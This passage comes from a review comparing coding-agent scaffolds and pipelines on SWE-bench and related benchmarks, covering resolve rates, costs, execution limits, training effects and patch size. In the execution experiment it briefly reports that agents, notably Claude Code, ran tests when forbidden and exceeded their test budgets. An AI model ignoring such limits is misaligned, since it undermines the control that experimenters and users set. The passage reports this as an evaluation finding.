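| System | Martinez and Franch | Rombaut | Ceka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | Fixed, no agent | Scaffold-driven, fixed pipeline | Workflow-based |
| Aider | Fixed, no agent | User-driven loop | – |
| AutoCodeRover | Scaffolded, several agents | Scaffold-driven, stages with loops inside | Workflow-based |
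| MASAI | Fixed, several agents | Excluded, no code released | Workflow-based |
| Moatless Tools | Scaffolded, one agent | Model-driven, Monte Carlo tree search | – |
| DARS | Scaffolded, one agent | Model-driven, depth-first tree search | – |
| SWE-agent | Open-ended, one agent | Model-driven, ReAct loop | Open-process |
| OpenHands | Open-ended, one agent | Model-driven, ReAct loop | Open-process |

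The schemes agree on the clearest cases. Everyone who classified Agentless called it a pipeline, and everyone who classified SWE-agent or OpenHands called it an open-ended agent. *Harness Engineering* covers only two of the eight systems, but it also places OpenHands among ordinary action loops. A comparison limited to Agentless, SWE-agent and OpenHands therefore largely avoids disputes about labels.

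Aider's labels differ because the researchers looked at different uses of it, so all three descriptions can be accurate. Rombaut describes the interactive tool, in which a person selects the files. Nobody does that in a benchmark run, and Martinez and Franch describe a process in which the model reads a map of the project and names the files to edit. *Harness Engineering* puts Aider's loop in its own category, for systems that reflect on errors, because the program returns failed checks to the model.

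The classification of Moatless Tools is more doubtful. Martinez and Franch classify its workflow as human-written because it offers three predefined "flows". But by their description, the flows differ in how the model calls its tools and which models they suit, and don't set the order of the repair stages. Rombaut's label, which comes from the code, seems better supported.

Classifications of DARS differ because they focus on different parts of the system. Martinez and Franch count two preset phases, one that generates patches and one in which a reviewer model scores them. Rombaut looks inside the first phase, where the model can search, edit and run code in any order. Tree search also makes it harder to say whether the program or the model chooses the next step. In Moatless, the model proposes possible actions, but the program uses their scores to decide which earlier point to continue from.

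AutoCodeRover's two labels are compatible. "Workflow-based" refers to its preset order of search and patch, and "scaffolded, several agents" adds that a model makes choices within each stage. It is less clear why Martinez and Franch separate it from MASAI, since both systems run agents within stages that follow a set order. By definition, fixed execution allows no autonomy. A footnote in their paper gives an agent with fixed execution as an example of an impossible combination, but two of their seven groups have this combination.

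The choice affects the group medians. AutoCodeRover and its successor SpecRover have three Verified entries, at 38.4%, 46.2% and 51.6%. Moving them into MASAI's group would lower that group's median from 63.4% to 50.8%, which is below the median for open-ended single agents.

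## Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model

A leaderboard can rank two scaffolds in the wrong order if they run different models. *SWE-Effi* (Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues, 2025) tested five scaffolds with three models on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With GPT-4o mini, Agentless, a fixed pipeline, resolved 26% of the tasks and SWE-agent, an open-ended agent, resolved 10%. With Qwen3-32B, Agentless resolved 48% and SWE-agent resolved 28%. A leaderboard that listed only Agentless with GPT-4o mini and SWE-agent with Qwen3-32B would put SWE-agent slightly ahead. Median leaderboard scores for each architecture can't correct for this, since every team chose its own model.

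Scaffolds that use the same model may still differ in their number of attempts, budget or search tools, which can make the comparison unfair. The results also apply only to the models tested. The same-model experiments that include a pipeline used models from 2024 and 2025, and the one with 2026 models compared only open-ended agents, so none of them show how pipelines compare with agents when both use 2026 models.

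### Agentless against open-ended agents

Two studies each compare Agentless with open-ended agents running the same model, and their results differ on which does better. One is the 50-task experiment by Fan and colleagues. The other, *ContextBench* (2026), ran five scaffolds with GPT-5 on 500 difficult tasks from four existing benchmarks.

| Model | Tasks | Agentless | SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
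| GPT-4o mini | 50 | 26% | 10% | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 28% | 12% | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50 | 48% | 28% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 500 | 45.2% | 49.0% | 49.0% |

The first three rows come from a small sample of 50 tasks. Each task is worth two percentage points, so Agentless's lead over OpenHands with Qwen3-32B amounts to seven tasks. Agentless leads with all three models, but the models attempted the same tasks, so an unusual sample would have affected all three rows.

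A bigger problem is that Agentless made about 80 model calls per task, generating many candidate patches and running tests to choose one, whereas each agent made a single attempt. Agentless Mini, the reduced version of the pipeline, made only two calls per task and used less than a second of local computing time, too little to run a test suite. It resolved 20%, 4% and 28% of the tasks with the three models, compared with 10%, 12% and 28% for SWE-agent. The fixed order of steps brought no consistent advantage with so few calls, so much of Agentless's lead in the table probably comes from generating many patches and choosing among them.

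In the experiments by Fan and colleagues, the choice of scaffold affected results almost as much as the choice of model. The three models' averages across scaffolds ranged from 16% to 35%, and the five scaffolds' averages across models ranged from 17% to 34%. Fan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the choice of model affects results more than the scaffold alone.

In *ContextBench*, the two other scaffolds also beat Agentless. mini-swe-agent resolved 47.2% of the tasks, and Prometheus, which runs agents inside fixed stages, resolved 51.2%. mini-swe-agent's lead is ten tasks out of 500, which could easily be due to chance. Prometheus's six-point lead is more suggestive of a real difference, but each system had only one scored attempt per task.

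The choice of tasks may have affected the result in both directions. More than half of the full benchmark's 1,136 tasks are in languages other than Python, while Xia and colleagues developed Agentless on Python projects. But the selection favoured tasks that few leaderboard systems had solved. Most of those systems are agents, so this may have removed tasks that are easy for agents.

Changing the model affected scores more than changing the scaffold did. With mini-swe-agent, scores ranged from 36.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 53.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a spread of nearly 17 points. The spread across the five scaffolds was 6 points.

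Earlier results with other models suggest that the Agentless pipeline loses its advantage over agents as models get better at using tools. Agentless solved far more SWE-bench Lite tasks than SWE-agent when both used GPT-4o, but finished slightly behind OpenHands on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This would fit the idea that the pipeline helped by making up for the models' weaknesses. But the tasks, scaffold versions and numbers of attempts also changed between these comparisons, so the trend is only a plausible reading of scattered results.

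### How much of the right code each scaffold finds

*ContextBench* also measured what each scaffold read. For every task, experienced developers started from the official fix and marked the code someone would need to see to write it. They then checked their selection by giving it to a model, usually asking for several patches and seeing whether at least one passed the tests. Recall is the share of the marked code that a scaffold retrieved, and precision is the share of the retrieved code that the developers had marked.

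| Scaffold with GPT-5 | Recall of files | Recall of classes and functions | Precision by line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 61% | 33% | 32% |
| mini-swe-agent | 68% | 65% | 30% |
| SWE-agent | 73% | 63% | 23% |
| OpenHands | 73% | 51% | 20% |
| Prometheus | 72% | 65% | 20% |

Agentless found much less of the relevant code than the agents did, as expected, since it can't search again after reading a file. The code it retrieved included slightly less irrelevant material. It found only half as many of the marked classes and functions as mini-swe-agent, yet its resolve rate was just two points lower. Either a model can often write a correct patch without seeing everything the developers marked, or generating several candidates partly makes up for the missing code.

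The study concludes that elaborate scaffolds are over-engineered for retrieval. It calls this the "bitter lesson" of coding agents, after the observation that general methods in AI tend to outlast hand-built ones. With only a shell, mini-swe-agent matches or beats the others on most retrieval measures. But SWE-agent, OpenHands and Prometheus each resolved slightly more tasks, so the retrieval scores alone don't show that their extra components are useless.

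A model may also retrieve relevant code and then not use it. When *ContextBench* ran four models in mini-swe-agent, all four opened relevant code and then left some of it out of the context they listed as essential for the patch. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 left out the most and also had the lowest resolve rates. A pipeline avoids this failure because it passes its selected code straight into the repair prompt, but it can't recover if it selected the wrong code.

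### Tokens, computing time and expensive failures

With Qwen3-32B, the model behind the best results in their experiment, Fan and colleagues recorded these averages per task:

| Scaffold | Model calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Local computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless Mini | 2 | 34,000 | 9,000 | 1 s |
| AutoCodeRover | 15 | 56,000 | 20,000 | 35 s |
| OpenHands | 20 | 335,000 | 17,000 | 103 s |
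| SWE-agent | 36 | 440,000 | 41,000 | 22 s |
| Agentless | 83 | 26,000 | 41,000 | 728 s |

The agents' large input counts come mainly from resending the history, which Fan and colleagues call the "token snowball". The input count for Agentless looks too low, however. It averages about 310 tokens per call, which leaves little room for an issue and the code around a bug. Fan and colleagues presumably counted a prompt once when the scaffold requested several answers to it. Agentless still uses few tokens, but the gap between it and the agents may be smaller than the table suggests.

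Agentless uses far more local computing time because it runs tests on many patches. To compare systems under a budget, Fan and colleagues plot the share of tasks resolved against the amount of a resource used, and take the area under the curve up to a cap. For *N* tasks and a cap of *C*, the score is

score = (1/*N*) × Σ (1 − *cᵢ*/*C*)

where the sum covers every resolved task whose use of the resource, *cᵢ*, stayed below the cap. A system that solved each of its tasks at no cost would score its full resolve rate.

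With a cap of 2 million tokens, Agentless scores 46.7%, close to its 48% without a cap and ahead of every other scaffold. With a cap of 30 minutes of local computing time, it falls to 30.3%, behind AutoCodeRover at 37.9% and OpenHands at 32.7%. Fan and colleagues switched off parallel processing to keep the measurement fair. In practice, a team could test many patches at the same time and wait much less, although it would still have to pay for the machines.

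Failed attempts can account for much of an agent's cost. With GPT-4o mini, SWE-agent made 181 calls and read 8.1 million tokens per task on average, but resolved 10% of the tasks. Its failures used more than four times the resources of its successes. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* found the same pattern in Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, which used an average of 698,000 tokens on unresolved tasks and 259,000 on resolved ones. Hard tasks take longer, so the extra tokens are not necessarily all wasted. But an agent without a low spending limit tends to spend the most on tasks it fails.

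A fixed pipeline makes about the same number of calls whether or not it succeeds, which limits the tokens it uses on failed tasks. Staged agents fall between fixed pipelines and open-ended agents. AutoCodeRover, which Fan and colleagues classify as procedural, used 56,000 input tokens per task with Qwen3-32B but 416,000 with Llama 3.3. The stages were the same, but the two models behaved differently within them.

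### Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode with the same six models

The most up-to-date comparison, *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026), covers only open-ended agents. It ran three of them with six recent models on 163 tasks, twice per task. The tasks are 113 bug fixes and 50 new features from 31 Python and Java projects, and none overlaps with existing issue-resolution benchmarks.

Averaged over the models, OpenCode resolved 33.0% of the tasks, Claude Code 32.8% and Codex 28.5%. Averaged over the agents, the models ranged from 22.3% to 46.6%, with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 at the top. The choice of model therefore mattered several times as much as the choice among these agents. The agents' order also varied with the model. Codex was behind Claude Code on average, but with DeepSeek-V4-Pro it resolved 40.5% of the tasks and Claude Code 39.3%.

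The agents differed more in cost. With Kimi K3, OpenCode and Claude Code scored almost the same (49.7% and 49.1%), but OpenCode cost less than the overall average of $1.59 per run and Claude Code cost more. Longer runs didn't reliably produce better patches, since Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored above average in well under the average time of 8.5 minutes.

Scaffolds with similar scores can also fail for different reasons. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read the trajectory of each failed run and name the earliest stage that went wrong. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model, it attributed failure to a missed requirement in 40.5% of all Claude Code runs and to faulty code in 7.4%. For Codex, the figures were 26.4% and 23.9%. The judge matched human reviewers on 46 of 50 sampled failures, so the difference is probably real, but the sample is far too small to confirm it for each pairing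 of scaffold and model.

Detailed plans did not guarantee success. The judge compared each trajectory with a plan reconstructed from the developers' fix. Claude Code's runs covered 79.7% of the places that needed editing and OpenCode's only 43.8%, yet OpenCode resolved slightly more tasks. The difference in coverage may only reflect how much of its plan each agent writes down. Still, this gives little reason to add a compulsory planning stage to a current agent, at least if the stage only makes the plan more explicit.

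### One agent across 35 releases

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* measured how much a scaffold's frequent updates matter by running each of 35 successive releases of Qwen Code twice on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, always with the same copy of Qwen3-Next-80B. The experiment compares an open-ended agent with its own earlier versions.

The resolve rate averaged 30.5% and ranged from 23% to 39% across releases, with no significant trend (ρ = 0.208, p = 0.231, where ρ is a rank correlation that would be 1 if every release beat the one before). Token use rose significantly (ρ = 0.743), from about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest. Later releases began with a prompt about 8% longer and took 18% more turns. The program resends the prompt and history at each turn, so the two increases compounded.

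Version 0.1.5, released a day after version 0.1.4, included rewritten search tools and a new format for tool output. Both versions resolved 26% of the tasks, but the newer one used 52% more tokens. The project's automated tests all passed because they checked whether the software worked, not how the agent behaved.

Some of the variation in resolve rates is noise. Two runs of the same release disagreed on 12.3% of tasks. This gives each release's average a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, enough to spread 35 identical releases over roughly ten points. The observed spread was 16 points, so some updates probably did help or hurt, but a gain of a few points from one release to the next is weak evidence of a real improvement. Later releases also took more turns, so the ten-minute limit on each run may have lowered their resolve rates.

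The label "Qwen Code with Qwen3-Next" therefore covers 35 systems whose token use differed by more than a factor of two.

### Tasks that only some scaffolds solve

Two scaffolds with the same score may solve different tasks. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading open-source scaffolds, all using GPT-4o, on the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite. The best solved 147 and the other four between 102 and 119. Together they solved 184 tasks, of which all five solved only 52.

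Hao and colleagues infer that scaffolds limit what a model can do, since the best one missed 37 tasks that the same model solved with other scaffolds. The conclusion is reasonable, but the effect is probably smaller than 37 tasks. They report one set of results per scaffold, and rerunning a single scaffold would also solve some new tasks by chance. If GPT-4o varied as much as Qwen Code did between runs, a second run of the best scaffold would add about 18 tasks (half of 12.3% of 300). Four more runs would add more, so chance could account for a good part of the 37.

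Nobody can collect all 184 in practice, either, because a team would have to run five scaffolds on every task and then identify the correct patch without seeing the hidden tests. The comparison also doesn't separate pipelines from agents. Ceka and colleagues provide better evidence on that difference, since they found issues that only one of the two designs resolved.

The rest of *ReCreate* suggests that this room for improvement is hard to exploit. In its main experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 studied an agent's past runs and rewrote the agent's prompts, tools and memory, while GPT-5 mini did the repairs. On 266 tasks from Django and SymPy, the rewritten scaffolds solved 162 and the best human-designed one solved 158. Gains were much larger in data science, where the starting scaffolds presumably contained less expert knowledge.

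Some gains have little to do with diagnosing bugs. Hao and colleagues noticed that agents sometimes committed their changes to version control before submitting, which left the evaluation with an empty patch. Adding a check before submission raised the pass rate by over 2%. A difference of that size between two scaffolds could therefore come from how they submit their changes.

### Repair with and without running code

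Agentless and an open-ended agent differ in many ways, including whether the model can run code and react to the result. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) changed only this factor. They gave three agents the first 100 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and the first 100 from Verified, under five sets of rules. Under the strictest, the agent could not run tests or project scripts, and the project's dependencies were not installed. Two others limited the agent to one and three test runs, respectively, a fourth asked it to consider the cost of each run, and the last set no limit.

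| Agent and model | Tasks | Forbidden | Budget of one | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lite | 63% | 61% | 64% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 64% | 64% | 67% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Lite | 74% | 68% | 73% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Verified | 73% | 72% | 75% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Lite | 7% | 14% | 6% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Verified | 13% | 17% | 14% |

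Forbidding execution made no significant difference to any agent's success rate on either set. Across the 400 paired runs of Claude Code and Codex, 21 tasks succeeded only with unlimited execution and 16 succeeded only without it. Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens and took about half as long when it couldn't run code. Codex saved much less because it used hundreds of thousands of tokens per task either way.

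Execution could still help, even though the experiments found no significant difference. With 100 tasks per comparison, only Codex on Verified passed a formal test showing that the true difference was probably under five points. Claude Code also tried to run tests about 0.8 times per task when the prompt forbade it, and some attempts worked, so Lin and colleagues repeated the Verified experiment with the test commands blocked. Claude Code then resolved 63 tasks instead of 67. That difference could be due to chance, but it is also consistent with a modest benefit from execution.

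The test budgets constrained the agents even less. Claude Code was allowed one test run per task but attempted more than six, so its results provide almost no evidence about the effect of limiting tests. OpenCode also ignored the one-run budget, but it performed best under that setting. It produced a patch for about three quarters of the tasks, compared with only about half when there was no limit and test output took up too much of its smaller context window.

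Lin and colleagues give two reasons why feedback helped so little. First, Claude Code and Codex usually found the right file without running anything, and they finished 54% to 66% of tasks in a single edit. Second, in 81% to 100% of their failed cases, the patch passed the agent's own checks but failed the official tests. This can happen when a check is based on the same misreading of the issue as the patch.

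Memorised fixes could also make execution look unnecessary, because a model that has memorised a fix can produce it without testing. Lin and colleagues argue that the models weren't reproducing stored text, since patches written with and without execution were identical in only 24% of cases for Claude Code and 1% for Codex. But a model can memorise the idea of a fix and write it differently each time. They also note that Qwen2.5-Coder's training ended before the release of Verified, but many of the fixes in Verified had been public for years by then and could easily have been in its training data.

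This experiment supports part of the original case for Agentless, since it suggests that repeatedly running and revising code contributes little on familiar bugs. It doesn't suggest that a pipeline can drop its tests. Agentless needs them to choose among its candidates, while the agents in the execution experiment had only one candidate to check.

The model also strongly influences how much testing an open-ended agent does. In public records from the SWE-bench leaderboards, Lin and colleagues counted 18.7 test runs per task for OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.1 for OpenHands with GPT-5. A team that upgrades its model may therefore get a very different amount of testing from the same scaffold.

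### Training on pipeline steps and working in a loop

Comparing two scaffolds with the same model may still favor one of them, because the model's training may have prepared it for that scaffold. Training a model inside an open-ended agent is difficult because a run can last for dozens of steps, and the only clear reward comes at the end. Slow or expensive scaffolds add to the difficulty because training requires an enormous number of runs. A pipeline instead breaks the work into single questions, such as which files to edit, and a program can score many of the answers directly.

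*SWE-RL* (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and ran it in Agentless Mini. The model was rewarded for writing patches whose text resembled the developers' own, so training didn't require running any code. The trained model resolved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified when Agentless Mini generated 500 patches and 30 tests per task. A reward based on text can score a correct fix poorly if it is written differently from the official one.

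In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter model to play two roles, fixing bugs and writing tests. A patch earned a reward only if it passed all the official tests, and a test earned one only if it failed on the original code and passed after the official fix. In use, the model writes forty patches and forty tests, and a program picks the patch that best makes failing tests pass without breaking those that already passed.

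This pipeline resolved 60.4% of Verified, the best published result for a pipeline of this type at the time. Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 public agent trajectories and ran it as an open-ended agent, which resolved 48.6% with one attempt per task. They conclude that the skills the model learned in the pipeline, such as finding the faulty code, editing it and reflecting on its own work, carried over to the open-ended agent.

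The number of attempts explains the pipeline's lead over the agent, 60.4% to 48.6%. With one patch and one test, the pipeline resolved 48.0%, almost the same as the agent. Sampling and selection added the other 12 points, as they apparently did for Agentless in the 50-task experiment. The agent had extra training, so this isn't a strict same-model comparison, but it comes closer than most to separating the effect of the order of steps from that of the number of attempts.

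Skills transferred from the pipeline training may not fully explain why the model later adapted to an agent loop with relatively few trajectories. Before the pipeline training, Yang and colleagues trained the model on about 150 billion tokens of software data. That mixture included 20 billion tokens of synthetic examples of reasoning and agent-like interaction, repeated four times. More than half of this early training therefore used material that could have prepared the model for a loop.

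Training models in agent loops could bias later comparisons in favour of agents. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* notes that developers reportedly optimise some models for particular harnesses, and the SWE-agent team has said that newer models need less help from special tools because of how companies train them. If GPT-5 had far more practice at running commands than at answering Agentless's isolated prompts, that practice would explain part of its slightly better performance with agents in *ContextBench*.

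A proper test would train one copy of a model on pipeline tasks and another on agent loops, then run both copies in both scaffolds. *Kimi-Dev* shows that pipeline training can lead to a competent agent, but it doesn't show how a model trained only in loops performs in a pipeline. The bias is therefore plausible, but its size is unknown. It matters most to researchers who want to know which design is better in principle. A team choosing a scaffold for an existing model has to accept its training as it is, so a scaffold that matches that training has a real advantage for them.

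## Comparisons of the patches

Two systems with the same resolve rate can give a maintainer very different code. One may fix a bug by changing a single condition, while the other adds a new helper, several extra checks and a test file. Both patches pass the hidden tests, so finding differences between the code that pipelines and agents write requires comparing the patches.

Ceka and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using the same five systems from which they built their flow graph:

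| System | Design | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Agentless | Fixed pipeline | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o |
| AutoCodeRover | Staged agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| MASAI | Staged agent | GPT-4o |
| SWE-agent | Open-ended agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o |
| OpenHands | Open-ended agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o |

Ceka and colleagues took most of the patches from the public records of SWE-bench submissions, so each submitting team had chosen its own prompts and spending limits. The size comparison covers about 400 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the systems had in common. The researchers classed tasks as easy (under 15 minutes), moderate (up to an hour) or hard (one to four hours), based on how long OpenAI's reviewers thought a fix would take.

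Patch size was measured by counting the files, hunks and lines in each patch. Similarity was measured by the edit distance between a system's patch and the developer's, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Edit distance is a crude measure because a one-character edit, such as changing `<` to `<=`, can break a program, while renaming a variable can take a hundred edits and leave the program's behavior unchanged.

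They therefore also sorted pairs of patches into the categories researchers use for copied code, or clones. Type 1 clones differ only in spacing, layout or comments. Type 2 clones can also differ in names and values, and type 3 clones can differ in some statements.

The size figures include patches that failed the hidden tests, but the similarity figures cover only patches that passed. A system can therefore look concise in the size figures because it often submitted too little code.

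### Patch length with Claude 3.5 Sonnet

| Author of the patch | Mean length in lines | Relative to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 22.0 | 0.6 |
| AutoCodeRover | 23.0 | 0.6 |
| Developers | 38.7 | 1 |
| SWE-agent | 101.5 | 2.6 |
| OpenHands | 474.2 | 12.3 |

When both systems used the same model, OpenHands's average patch was more than twenty times as long as Agentless's. Ceka and colleagues conclude that workflow-based systems write concise patches similar to the developers' own on simpler tasks, while open-ended agents often write much longer ones.

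A second study, *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026), supports this ranking. It examined only successful patches, from 28 systems on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-agent's patches contained 691% more changes than the developers' patches, while Agentless's were close to the developers' in size. The median system's patches contained 122% more changes than the developers'. Failed patches therefore don't explain why SWE-agent's patches are longer, but some of the difference could come from the models, which varied across the 28 systems.

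However, the averages exaggerate how differently the two designs repair code, because a few very large patches can greatly raise a mean. If 99 patches have 20 lines each and one has 5,000, the mean is about 70 lines, more than three times the typical length. OpenHands's mean of 474 lines is therefore a poor guide to the usual length of its patches.

New files also inflate the agents' figures, because SWE-agent submits any reproduction script that the model didn't delete, while Agentless keeps its reproducers outside the patch. If both systems wrote the same one-line repair and the same 40-line reproducer, SWE-agent's patch could be 41 lines long and Agentless's only one line. Size comparisons could exclude edits to tests, documentation and temporary scripts, as *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026), a comparison of six scaffolds, did before grading each patch.

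The developers' figure of 38.7 lines, by contrast, excludes their tests, which SWE-bench keeps for grading. An agent that wrote the same repair and regression test as the developer would therefore appear more verbose.

The line counts also seem to include unchanged text. A diff normally prints three lines of context on each side of an edit, plus headers, which adds about eleven lines to a patch with one edit in one file. Agentless's average of 22 lines may therefore include only about eleven changed lines. This padding makes up a larger share of short patches than of long ones, so removing it would widen the relative gap between Agentless and OpenHands.

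### A 7-line fix and a 53-line fix

The bug astropy-14096 shows how two working patches can differ. It concerns `SkyCoord`, the class that Astropy uses for positions in the sky. Suppose a user extends the class with a property that contains a mistake:

```python
class Place(SkyCoord):
    @property
    def label(self):
        return self.nickname     # no such attribute
```

Reading `place.label` should produce an error saying that `nickname` doesn't exist. Astropy instead reported that `label` doesn't exist, which pointed the user to the wrong attribute. When Python can't read an attribute normally, it calls a fallback method named `__getattr__`. Reading `label` failed because `nickname` was missing, so Python called `SkyCoord`'s fallback for `label`, which raised its own error about `label`.

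The developer's fix is 7 lines long. It replaces the hand-written message with a call to Python's normal lookup:

```python
return self.__getattribute__(attr)
```

This runs the property again, and Python raises the original error about `nickname`.

Ceka and colleagues compare the developer's patch with a 53-line agent patch. The agent's patch tries the normal lookup, catches the error, and searches the class and its parents for the attribute's name to work out whether the attribute is missing or its code has failed. It then applies a rewritten version of `SkyCoord`'s rules for finding coordinate frames, and ends with the same kind of hand-written message that the developer removed.

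Both patches resolve the issue, but the longer one is harder to review because it rewrites rules for coordinate frames that already worked. A reviewer has to check that the new version treats every case as the old one did. The developer's fix is short because its author saw that Python could already produce the right message.

The example is a better illustration of verbosity than of a scaffold's effect. The 53-line patch came from Learn-by-interact, another system on the SWE-bench leaderboard that used Claude 3.5, which was not one of the five systems in the size comparison. A model could write the same 53 lines in response to a single pipeline prompt.

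### Short patches on hard tasks

Patches from Agentless, a fixed pipeline, grew less on hard tasks than developers' patches did. The developers' patches for these tasks averaged 115.9 lines in 2.11 files, three times their overall average length, while Agentless's averaged 33.2 lines in 1.08 files, one and a half times their overall average length.

Agentless's patches on these tasks changed an average of 1.08 files. If none were empty, each changed at least one file, so at most about 8% changed more than one. Changing what a function accepts can require updates in each file that calls it, and a patch that omits those updates is shorter but leaves the program broken. The averages include failed patches, so some of Agentless's patches on hard tasks are probably short because they are incomplete. Verified has only 42 hard tasks, so these averages are less certain than the overall ones.

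Agentless's design may also favour short patches. It shows the model only the code around the locations it has chosen, so the model has little reason to edit anything else. Its final vote gives short candidates an advantage, whether or not they are complete, because forty attempts are more likely to produce exactly the same one-line change than exactly the same fifty-line change.

Correct patches also become less like the developers' as tasks get harder. Ceka and colleagues compared 192 patches that Agentless wrote with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which passed the hidden tests, with the developers' fixes:

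| | Easy tasks | All tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same code as the developer's (type 1) | 39% | 28% | 0% |
| No recognisable similarity | 8% | 14% | 40% |
| Median edit distance | 132 characters | – | 303 characters |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet also labelled the similarity of each pair, and its labels agreed well with people's in a manual check (κ = 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

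On easy tasks, the pipeline often wrote exactly the same fix as the developer. This may partly reflect good judgement, but a one-line bug has few sensible repairs, and the model may have seen the published fix in training. Identical code is therefore weak evidence that the model worked as a developer would.

Ceka and colleagues read twelve of the patches with no recognisable similarity. Agentless tended to add a condition where the bug appeared and leave the surrounding structure alone. The developers more often changed several places or reorganised the code. For example, when fixing bugs in the plotting library Matplotlib and the algebra library SymPy, the developers restructured the control flow or moved logic into properties of a class, while Agentless kept the existing structure.

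A small local change can be the better choice because it is easier to review and less likely to disturb other code, but it can also leave the underlying cause in place. Pipelines write patches like the developers' for simple bugs but not for hard ones, where Agentless wrote less code than the developers and often a different kind of fix.

### Issues that only some systems solve

The five systems in the comparison also solved different tasks. All five solved 27 of the 261 moderate tasks in SWE-bench Verified, some but not all solved another 141, and none solved the remaining 93. Some tasks were solved only by workflow-based systems and others only by open-ended agents. Ceka and colleagues think the workflow-based systems are better at concise, local fixes and the open-ended agents at complex refactoring, and they suggest combining the two.

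Differences between the models account for some of this disagreement. AutoCodeRover ran only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and MASAI ran only GPT-4o, so the five systems cannot all have used the same model. The number of problems solved by all five also cannot exceed the number solved by the weakest, so a single poor pairing of model and scaffold can make the overlap look small even if the other four agree closely.

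Zhao and colleagues removed the first of these problems by running six scaffolds with each of three models on the same 100 Verified tasks. The models are small enough to run on one graphics card, and the team selected them in July 2026. These are the scores for two of them:

| Scaffold | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 63 | 42 |
| OpenCode | 61 | 51 |
| mini-swe-agent | 57 | 49 |
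| Agentless, one candidate and no tests | 39 | 23 |
| SWE-agent | 22 | 51 |
| AutoCodeRover | 19 | 28 |
| Solved by at least one | 79 | 62 |
| Solved by all six | 5 | 15 |

With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the six scaffolds solved 79 different tasks between them, and all six solved 5 of these. They could have shared at most 19, because AutoCodeRover solved only 19. If each scaffold's successes had been independent of the others', they would have shared fewer than one task on average and solved about 98 between them. Some tasks are easy in almost any scaffold, but each scaffold also fails on tasks that the same model can solve in another scaffold.

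The design accounts for only part of these differences. OpenHands, OpenCode, mini-swe-agent and SWE-agent are all open-ended agents, yet the number of tasks each solved with Qwen3-Coder-Next ranged from 22 to 63. SWE-agent solved 22 tasks with that model and 51 with GLM-4.7-Flash, where it tied for first. Each pairing of system and model attempted each task only once, so luck also accounts for some of the differences.

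Agentless ran here without the sampling and testing that accounted for much of its success in 2024. Its low scores therefore show how a stripped-down pipeline compares with complete agents, and a full version might solve a different set of tasks.

### Testing whether each edit is needed

Length alone can't show whether a patch contains unnecessary changes, because useful tests can make a patch long and even a short patch may include a pointless change. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) tested the edits directly in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*

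They took patches that had already passed the hidden tests and split each one into units. A unit is a block of neighbouring changed lines, much like a hunk, and a new file counts as one unit. They then undid one unit at a time and ran the hidden tests again. If the tests failed, the patch needed that unit. The score, called necessity precision, is

necessity precision = needed units / all units

Suppose an issue reports that `parse_date("")` raises an error when it should return `None`. An agent's patch has four units: the fix, an extra type check, a renamed variable and a debugging message. The fix is the only unit whose removal makes a test fail, so the patch scores 1/4. A score of 1 means that removing any single unit breaks a test, although it may be possible to remove two together without breaking one.

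Goel and colleagues applied this to 6,728 successful SWE-bench Verified patches written by 18 recent models in GitHub's Copilot CLI. They focused on units of program code because the benchmark replaces the test files before grading, so its results can't show whether a new test is needed.

The agents' patches were longer than the developers', as in the earlier studies. For the median model, the result depended on which lines Goel and colleagues counted:

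| Lines counted | Agent's total relative to the developer's |
|---|---|
| All files | 2.33 |
| Everything except test files | 1.09 |
| Program code only | 0.86 |

The agents changed slightly less program code than the developers. Of the agents' edits that were unnecessary for passing the hidden tests or could not be checked by them, 61% were in test files and 13% were documentation. Many of those tests were useful. When Goel and colleagues inserted small artificial bugs, the agents' tests caught 68% of them, while the project's existing tests in the same files caught 46%.

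Most of the code in the patches was necessary. The average score was 0.887 for agents and 0.864 for developers on the same tasks. Model scores ranged from 0.765 for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 0.946 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Eleven models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers. The three that left significantly more were all versions of Gemini Flash.

The number of unneeded code units a model left per task had almost no relation to how many tasks it solved. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash resolved similar shares of the tasks (80.6% and 81.4%), but Claude left 0.34 unneeded code units per task and Gemini left 1.23.

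Agents and developers also scored about the same on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages, at 0.797 and 0.785 respectively. However, 58% of the extra edits on this benchmark were program code, and the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code (ρ = −0.59). The reassuring result about tests and documentation therefore applies to short bug fixes and may not extend to larger features.

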